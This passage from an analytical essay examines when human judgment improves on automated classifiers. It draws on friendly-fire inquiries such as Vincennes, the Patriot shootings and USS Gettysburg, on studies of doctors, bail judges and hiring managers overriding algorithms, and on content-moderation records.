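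Flight plans and timetables help identify aircraft if they are accurate and enemies don't exploit them. Eighteen commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, so an aircraft's presence on a route did little to identify it. Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed the routes with their transponders replying in the civilian mode. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation into the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655, concluded that only visual identification could reliably separate airliners from attackers. That required a friendly fighter nearby, and the Navy did not have enough fighters to keep one there all the time.

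The time available to identify an aircraft depends on its speed and distance. At 380 knots, an aircraft covers more than six nautical miles a minute. The cruiser USS Vincennes first detected Flight 655 at 47 miles, and about six minutes later the airliner was 13 miles away, the maximum range of Iran's Maverick missiles.

### The false missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more, and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. The Soviet Union never published an inquiry, so the story rests mainly on recollections that Petrov and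 a retired general made public in the 1990s and later.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a surprise American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because the aim would be to destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate, and five could not do that. He thought the new satellite system was unreliable. The specialists who watched the satellite images could not see the missiles, and ground radars showed nothing.

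These reasons vary in strength. The radars could not have detected real missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the first minutes was little evidence of a false alarm. The system's newness was a reason to doubt any alarm, true or false. The number of missiles was stronger evidence, but interpreting it required knowledge of why a government would start a nuclear war, which the computer did not have.

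Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Calling it false still made sense because one possible error could do far more harm than the other. If five missiles had been on their way, the Soviet Union would have lost some minutes of warning by waiting for the radars, but not its ability to strike back. Reporting a false attack as real could have helped start a nuclear war.

In the Petrov case, a person used contextual judgment and reached the right answer. The case can't show how well Petrov could tell false alarms from real ones, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right every time.

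### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking, displays and missile control, but it could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had to. An operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after it left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that both airliners and fighters used.

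The ship's data tapes allowed investigators to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported after the shooting.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, a civilian code | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Height | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

The military code was probably a real signal from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor interrogated transponders with a separate device, whose search area did not follow the target unless the operator moved it by hand. For almost 90 seconds it stayed near Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much farther than normal. The supervisor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the team did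 not question the label after that.

The error about height is harder to explain, because the crew member who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a screen showing that it was climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. Three colleagues also believed the aircraft was descending, but they may have picked this up from the first report. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at his own screen. The large displays the captain was watching did not show height.

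Some contextual facts pointed to an airliner. A timetable on the ship listed Flight 655 for that morning, and the identification supervisor checked it when the aircraft first appeared. But the flight had left 27 minutes late, so no airliner seemed to be due. The aircraft was inside a commercial air route but more than three miles from the centre line, a distance the captain thought unusual. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this by raising a hand.

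Other contextual facts pointed to an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle with the US Navy. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, probably because its pilot was too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the emergency frequency. The crew therefore had far more context than Aegis, but much of it was misleading.

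The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, based on its course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Another crew member recalled identifying it as a flight taking pilgrims to Mecca. So people could reach the right answer from the evidence, but the crew of Sides did so in easier conditions, because their ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

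The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that the report was decisive. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an attacker could also have transmitted a civilian code or climbed. The captain would then have faced the same choice with less than five minutes to make it.

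### The Black Hawk helicopters, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying Kurdish representatives and officers from several countries. The fighters were clearing the area ahead of other flights, under the control of an AWACS, a radar aircraft with a team of controllers aboard.

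GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, records that the fighter pilots detected two helicopters on radar but could not identify them electronically. They reported this to the AWACS crew twice. The crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots.

The pilots then tried to identify the helicopters by eye, as the rules required. Each made one pass, at a speed, height and distance that made them unlikely to see any markings. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds, which are Russian-designed. The second pilot could not positively identify them but did not say so. The wrong classification therefore came from a person looking directly at the target, after the machine had given none.

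The pilots could have learned the decisive fact over the radio, and using it would almost certainly have stopped the attack. Officials of the operation told GAO that the pilots had no reason to hurry, so time pressure doesn't explain the failure. The rules also required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to call off the attack, but they did not. Afterwards, the military began listing Black Hawk flight times in the daily orders for aircrews, so that pilots would have them without asking.

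### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. Both crew members died. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it seemed to be heading for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic query, probably because its transponder had lost power.

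According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The crew had trained on generic threats, but not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Register (2004) reports that the crew relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic.

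Other units knew about the friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The British investigators thought that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had more information. They also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. Waiting a few more seconds before trusting the computer would have been the better decision, though it would have risked letting a real missile hit the battery.

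On 2 April, two Patriots shot down an American F/A-18C that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In a separate incident described in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

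The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its classified report on the Patriot. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the system had too much autonomy, identified aircraft poorly, and could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. The board wanted troops to play a greater role in choosing targets.

People made the decision to fire on the Tornado, so giving them a greater role would not have been enough to save it. They knew little that the computer didn't, so automation bias was only part of the problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that, over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. To benefit from human judgment,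 the Army would have had to give crews both information about nearby flights and practice in using it.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed by one or two plane-lengths. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the inquiry that the Navy published in December 2025, explains that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at the ships that night.

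The electronic interrogation system and Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, should have marked the jets as friendly, but both had been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times, the jets were labeled "unknown" on the cruiser, and observers there believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The missing facts were therefore that friendly jets were still in the air and that the identification systems weren't working. The aircrew and people on the carrier knew about the jets. Some of the cruiser's crew knew about the earlier faults, but the sailors on duty did not know the interrogation system was down. If they had, they could have given less weight to the lack of a friendly reply, as soldiers in a simulator experiment did when told how reliable their identification aid was.

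The strike group's lawyer noticed that one of the supposed missiles had "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, at about the time the shooting began. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The cruiser had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

Several other factors limited what the cruiser's crew knew. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped to plan that day's attack on the Houthis. Its radar coverage was reduced while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had technical problems. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as a cause, meaning the crew did not challenge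 the mistake firmly enough.

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. Using that information would have prevented the shooting. But they also found that the captain had little awareness of the situation and that the crew could not restore it, so the information could have been available without anyone putting it together in time.

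### The cases compared

| Incident | What the machine indicated | What contextual facts existed | Who had them | Would using them have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Five American missiles, with the highest reliability rating | A real first strike would be much larger, and the system was new | Petrov | Petrov used them and rejected the alarm |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus a stray military code on a separate device | A listed but late airliner on an air route, and also recent threats and a battle in progress | The crew of Vincennes. On Sides, the captain judged the aircraft harmless | Reviewers disagreed |
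| Black Hawks, 1994 | No friendly reply | American helicopters were in the area | The AWACS crew | Almost certainly |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, with no friendly reply | Friendly aircraft were returning to Kuwait | Other units, with poor links to the battery | Probably |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | A ballistic missile | An American jet was returning to its carrier | The pilot and the carrier | Probably, if the fact had reached the batteries in time |
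| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | An unknown object, with no friendly reply | Jets were still landing, and identification systems were failing | The aircrew, the carrier and some of the cruiser's crew | Yes, according to the Navy |

In the shootings of 1994, 2003 and 2024, someone on the same side knew the decisive fact, but the person who fired did not. A classifier connected to that source could also have used the fact. Only Petrov's knowledge of strategy would have been hard to add to a machine at the time. On Vincennes, the crew's consoles showed the correct altitude, and closer attention to them would have helped more than extra context.

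Two incidents in 2026 do not yet support any conclusion about automation because investigators have not published the causes. On 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Abraham's *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (2026) reports that US Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. The US military has blamed "incorrect targeting" for the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, but The Daily News' *'Incorrect targeting' cited in US jet crash* (2026) reports that a full investigation is still under way.

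### What inquiries can and cannot show

Inquiries are good at showing how a crew lost or misused context. The investigators of the Vincennes shooting could reconstruct, second by second, what Aegis recorded and which buttons many of the operators pressed. They found that people sincerely remembered numbers that their screens had not shown. One operator firmly remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet before the missiles hit it, but it passed that height only afterwards, as it fell. Interviews without the tapes would have produced a convincing but false account. The inquiry also examined decisions made amid fear and confusion that no laboratory could ethically reproduce.

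Even a thorough inquiry has gaps. The system on Vincennes did not save the console actions of the captain and the two senior officers who advised him, so nobody knows what was on their own screens. The US Air Force board had 42 days to investigate the Black Hawk shootdown. GAO later found that the board had wrongly blamed the missing electronic reply on the helicopters using an incorrect code, and had cited false testimony that the officer on the AWACS had no authority to intervene. The US Defense Department refused to let GAO interview some key officials. Armed forces also investigate themselves, and may have reasons to prefer some explanations. Crowe's review, for example, put the main responsibility for Flight 655 on Iran.

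Inquiries can't provide error rates, because nobody investigates the correct identifications. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in 2003, consistent with two out of 11. That percentage doesn't show what share of friendly aircraft Patriots shot at. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 missions in the first month of the war, so about one in 20,000 ended with a Patriot firing on the aircraft. That is also a poor measure of the error rate, since some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

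Neither figure shows whether people were better than the computer. That would require counting the friendly aircraft that the computer misclassified but the crew recognised, and the real threats that the computer classified correctly but the crew doubted. Correct decisions to hold fire rarely lead to an inquiry. The Register quotes a witness who described a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" Such stories suggest that people sometimes prevent mistakes, but don't show how often.

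According to the Vincennes inquiry, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before the shooting, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The inquiry also reports that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's Oman control centre in one week that July. So crews hardly ever challenged an airliner, let alone fired at one. This is evidence that they usually recognised airliners, but it doesn't show how well they would have recognised an attacker flying like one.

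Finding an equipment fault doesn't tell investigators how often mistakes happen. After the Gettysburg shooting, the US Navy found that the electronic identification problem was not limited to cruisers. More than 30 of its surface warships had fought in the region over two years. An inquiry into one ship cannot show how many other crews faced the same fault and still identified their targets correctly, or how many never had to make a difficult decision.

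Hindsight also makes the decisive clue look obvious. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended judged the outcome more predictable than did people who didn't know it. Anyone who reads about Flight 655 knows that it was an airliner, so the timetable stands out more than the intelligence warnings, but the captain had more than a dozen reasons to expect an attack that day.

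One of those reasons was an error in the opposite direction. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. A rule based on the Stark case alone might favor firing early, and one based on the Vincennes case alone might favor waiting, so either rule would probably cause the other mistake. To judge how useful a clue is, an evaluator has to know how often it appears with attackers and how often with harmless aircraft.

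Fogarty proposed obtaining such data from live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to other drones simulating an attack. Because the organisers would know every drone's true identity, they could count correct decisions as well as mistakes. They could also run a classifier on recordings of the exercises and compare its errors with the crew's.

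## Records of professionals overriding algorithms

Accident inquiries start from a mistake, so they leave out correct decisions. An organisation that records every algorithm output alongside the final human decision avoids this problem and can count how often its staff override the algorithm. To find out whether the overrides help, it also needs the correct answer for each case, which most such records lack.

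### Corrections that nobody checked

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Software in the machine drafts an interpretation, which a doctor then accepts or edits. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the draft and final versions of 159,630 reports from a Los Angeles hospital between 2011 and 2023. Doctors had changed 31.3% of the drafts. The table shows some of the most common changes.

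| Finding | What doctors did | Reports | Share of edited reports where the change was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QT interval (the heart is slow to reset between beats) | Added it | 2,565 | 5.6% |
| Electronic ventricular pacemaker | Added it | 1,826 | 3.7% |
| Inferior infarct (damage to the lower wall of the heart) | Deleted it | 1,925 | 32.0% |
| Anterior infarct (damage to the front wall) | Deleted it | 1,371 | 44.6% |

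The percentages cover only the reports that doctors edited. Doctors left another 109,741 reports unchanged, so they rejected a smaller share of all infarct findings than the table suggests.

Some of these edits may reflect information from outside the ECG, since a doctor can look up whether a patient has a pacemaker. Others needed only the ECG. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software may omit a prolonged QT interval when the ECG has other abnormalities.

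The researchers did not check the doctors' edits against a third opinion, a heart scan or the patients' later health, so their data can't support their conclusion that doctors' oversight is indispensable. They counted any difference in the text as a change, even a rewording. The eight busiest readers deleted 76.0% of the pacemaker findings in the reports they edited, and the other doctors deleted 51.3%. Unless the two groups saw different kinds of ECG, at least one group was deleting too many or too few.

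The share of reports that doctors edited fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, when the hospital had a newer version of the software. Better software is the most likely reason. But doctors would also edit less if they had come to trust the software, and they may not have read every unedited report carefully.

Doctors often override prescribing alerts, such as warnings that two drugs interact. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. A high override rate alone can't show that most alerts are useless, though it is usually interpreted that way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts warn of a real danger and that doctors override 900, or 90%. Doctors who read every alert carefully could heed all 50 real warnings, along with 50 needless ones. Doctors who dismissed 900 alerts at random would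 heed only about five of the real ones.

*Learning from Disagreement* argues that each override is a valuable signal, because an expert who knows the patient preferred another action to the recommended one. Developers could train AI systems on these preferences. But the expert may be wrong, and a system trained on careless doctors' choices would learn to dismiss real dangers. A lack of harm after an override doesn't prove the override was right, since a dangerous combination of drugs may harm only a few of the patients who take it.

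Doctors' comments on AI summaries of medical records show which problems they noticed, though without an independent check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports written comments from 10 doctors on 147 summaries. The most common type of comment was praise (71 instances). The doctors reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, and another called a heart-valve problem moderate when the specialist had written "severe".

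Some of the omissions happened because the tool lacked context, as it could process only 8,192 tokens (a few thousand words) at a time. In 27 comments, doctors complained about such technical limits. The tool used the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and current models accept far longer inputs. In other cases, the tool left out a fact that was in a note it had summarised.

The comments probably understate the omissions. A doctor can see a false statement in the summary and question it, but can spot a missing fact only by already knowing it or reading the original notes. A doctor who relies on the summary therefore loses contextual information that could have justified an override.

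### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what professionals do when an algorithm is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the software flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

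For more than a year, the software sometimes miscalculated the scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of real values. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could compare them with the ones the workers had seen.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers often noticed when the score was too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of calls whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to investigate more of the calls whose score was too low, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families investigated after those calls, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

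Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reanalysed the data, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high as for calls with the same correct score and no error. The odds that the investigation led to services or a reopened case were 2.8 times as high. The fault did not affect calls at random, so these calls may have been riskier than their correct scores implied. That would also explain why the workers treated them differently.

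Workers were less successful when the error was a false flag. They investigated 57% of falsely flagged calls, compared with 66% of all flagged calls, so they partly discounted the false flags. Even so, the later analysis suggests that a false flag made an investigation more likely than for similar unflagged calls, and that these investigations found a need for services less often. There were only 41 such calls, so this is weak evidence of automation bias.

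The workers had useful information that the software lacked only because the software had failed. They had listened to the call, could still open the correct records, and in many cases had learned the job before the software arrived. An algorithm that read its inputs properly would also have had much of this information. The case therefore supports keeping a person with independent access to the data as a protection against faults. It doesn't show that people outperform a working classifier, and neither analysis reports what share of individual workers made helpful overrides.

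It also provides little information about calls that the workers decided not to investigate. No social worker visited those families, so no one recorded whether they needed help.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

The missing outcomes for these families are an example of selective labels, which can make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose 1,000 patients with chest pain arrive at an emergency department. A doctor and a classifier would each admit 300 and send 700 home, but would choose partly different patients. Assume for simplicity that admission always prevents an emergency, so the better decisions are those that lead to fewer emergencies among the 700 patients sent home.

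| Patients | Doctor's decision | Classifier's decision | Emergencies if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Home | Home | 6 |
| 100 | Home | Admit | 8 |
| 100 | Admit | Home | Unknown |
| 200 | Admit | Admit | Unknown, but not needed |

The doctor's patients had 14 emergencies at home. The classifier's would have had six, plus an unknown number among the 100 patients whom only the doctor admitted. If these 100 had done as well as the 600, whom the classifier would also have sent home, they would add one emergency, for a total of seven, half the doctor's. But the doctor may have admitted them because they looked grey and short of breath. If 20 of them would have had an emergency, the classifier's total is 26, almost twice the doctor's.

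One remedy is to calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about the unknown outcomes. Here, anywhere from none to all of the 100 would have had an emergency, so the classifier's total lies between 6 and 106. This range is valid but too wide to show which is better.

Comparing strict deciders with lenient ones can narrow the range. Suppose a more lenient doctor works alternate shifts and sees 1,000 similar patients. Of the 700 whom the classifier would send home, this doctor sends home 686, and 17 of them have an emergency. The outcomes of the other 14 are unknown, so the classifier would send home between 17 and 31 patients with emergencies. Even the lower figure exceeds the 14 whom the strict doctor sent home, so the strict doctor chose better than the classifier.

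The method requires patients to be assigned to doctors at random, or nearly so. The comparison is misleading if the lenient doctor works quiet mornings with healthier patients, or if the two doctors treat patients differently before sending them home. When no doctor is lenient enough, researchers can plot each doctor's emergency rate against the share of patients that doctor sends home, draw a line through the points and extend it to 100%, but the answer then depends on the shape of the line.

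The same gap affects records of emergency admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding. Sepsis prediction models raise a related problem, because an alert can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

A parole officer's choice of supervision level can affect whether a parolee reoffends. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm had recommended. The officers may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores indicated. But if strict supervision reduces reoffending among parolees in general, officers could have achieved the same result by choosing people at random.

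### Judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between lenient and strict judges to study bail in a large city on the US east coast. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case ends. By law, the judge may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm based on facts such as age and past arrests recommends release or detention. The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

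A judge's decisions can differ from an algorithm's both in how much risk they accept and in which defendants they treat as risky. To isolate the second difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores.

Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if all such defendants had been released, then repeated this for each score.

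An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10%, or about six of the 62, did better. Overall, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better choosing at random whom to release.

The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. This implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so, and that the judges were, on average, detaining the safer people. The 9% is imprecise and could be around 20%, given the statistical uncertainty in the 14.7%.

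The conclusion depends heavily on data from the lenient judges. If the researchers had allowed for any behavior by the detained defendants, from perfect to the worst possible, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each risk score and allowed the same range for the remaining outcomes, the share was at least 87%.

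The result doesn't show how judges would do with richer information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. Their extra information was therefore mostly details in the report that the algorithm did not use, such as specifics of the charge, homelessness and a court officer's concerns. The algorithm was also a simple points system, and 95% of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

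### Managers and a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The study mainly measured success by how long workers stayed, because the firms paid to train them and half left within 99 days.

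Workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the hiring test, but managers did not follow it strictly. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The 445 managers made, on average, 22% of the exceptions their applicant pools allowed.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which should not have happened if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers hired stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after adjusting for the location and the mix of applicants. These managers did not hire more productive workers either, although the firms provided output figures for only about a quarter of hires.

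The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because better-rated applicants turned the job down. Controlling for local unemployment and similar factors can only partly correct for this. The data also have a selective-labels problem, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

A partial remedy was to look at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence against hiring red applicants was stronger. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than they did, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. These comparisons leave out everyone who had found another job in the meantime.

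The results of Hoffman and colleagues imply that managers who make many exceptions often do so by mistake or because of their own preferences. The results don't imply that a ban on exceptions would be best, because some managers may have had good reasons for a few of their exceptions. The study doesn't estimate what share of managers made helpful exceptions.

### What separates helpful from harmful overrides

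In the hiring study, the managers who overrode most often got the worst results. Among the judges, the better and worse ones overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded histories, so a supervisor who monitored only override rates would not have found the good judges. Experience, politics and legal training did not distinguish the two groups either. Only past work in law enforcement had a clear association, and judges with that background were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

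The better and worse judges differed in how they used information beyond the recorded facts. Angelova and colleagues built models that imitated the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, much like the bootstrapping formulas in lens-model research. The models of the better and worse judges performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their models, probably because they used other information well, while the worse judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added made their decisions less accurate.

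At the same risk score, the worse judges were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though this did predict misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges emphasised mental health, drug use and ability to pay. So extra information helps only people who can tell which facts matter.

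The worse bail judges were also less consistent. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review risk scores in court and distinguish relevant facts that an algorithm lacks from "noise" such as a judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. The bail judges' reactions to earlier cases are an example of noise. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other defendants over their next four shifts, although the earlier case gave almost no information about those defendants. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

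These contrasts are only suggestive because the researchers sorted the judges by estimated results. The better group contained every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did do worse. Still, the differences were not just luck. Judges whose misconduct rates were predicted, from the first half of their cases, to be one point worse than the algorithm's were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. A court could therefore use past results to decide whose overrides to allow, if it has enough cases per judge.

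Feedback might help people learn when to override, but none of these studies varied it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend telling managers more about how their hires turn out, since the managers in their study generally did not supervise the people they hired. Because of selective labels, a judge can learn that a released defendant missed a court date but never that a detained one would have turned up, so an overly cautious judge gets less evidence of their mistakes than an overly lenient one.

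Fear of blame may also affect when professionals override algorithms. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation reducing a judge's liability if the defendant later causes harm. If so, some judges follow an algorithm because it protects them, and some who override it in favour of detention may be avoiding blame.

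A decision-maker may also have legitimate aims that the algorithm ignores. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges did worse than the algorithm because they were trying to prevent the most serious crimes. Even when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. That test was possible because bail law in the city allowed only one aim. In felony sentencing, judges may also consider aims such as punishment. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. If a judge gives a short sentence to a high-risk defendant who played a minor part in a crime, later reoffending does not show that the override was a mistake.

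## Records of automated content moderation on large platforms

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), human reviewers clear millions of videos every quarter that the company's automated systems had flagged. Platforms also publish how many users appeal removals and how many get their posts back. These records cover far more decisions than the studies of bail judges and hiring managers, but each decision can be checked only against another person's reading of the same post.

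### From detection to appeal

Much of what is public about automated content moderation comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body of 21 human rights experts that Meta set up to review moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes two kinds of automated check. In one, software compares an image or video with a bank of items that reviewers have already judged, and treats any match as the reviewers treated the original. In the other, a classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Meta's classifiers also score how serious the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading. Depending on the scores, the system leaves the post up, removes it or sends it to a reviewer. Users can also report posts that the software missed.

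Raw moderation records make it hard to compare reviewers with classifiers, because the reviewers get the doubtful posts. Suppose a classifier decides 900 clear cases itself and gets 1% of them wrong, then passes 100 doubtful ones to reviewers, who get 20% wrong. The reviewers' error rate is 20 times as high, but the classifier might have got 40% of those same doubtful posts wrong.

A removal can also count against the account, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions or a ban. Users can appeal. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a person reviews every appeal on YouTube and upholds or reverses the decision. Meta lets users who appeal say what they meant. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of the people appealing used this option. Of those, one in five said they were raising awareness,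 and one in three said the post was a joke. The option is an easy way to collect side information, although someone who posted a sincere insult also has a reason to call it a joke.

Requests for human review may no longer go to a person. Meta had handed roughly half of them to language models, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report from June 2026. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

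### Why the same words can be harmless or abusive

Satire often repeats a hateful claim to mock it, and a reader may need to know the author's usual views to recognize the mockery. Someone who reposts a threat they received publishes the same words as the person who made it, and the only sign of disapproval may be a caption or an earlier post. In news reporting, which account posted the footage matters more than the images, since a newspaper and an armed group can both publish footage of the same killing.

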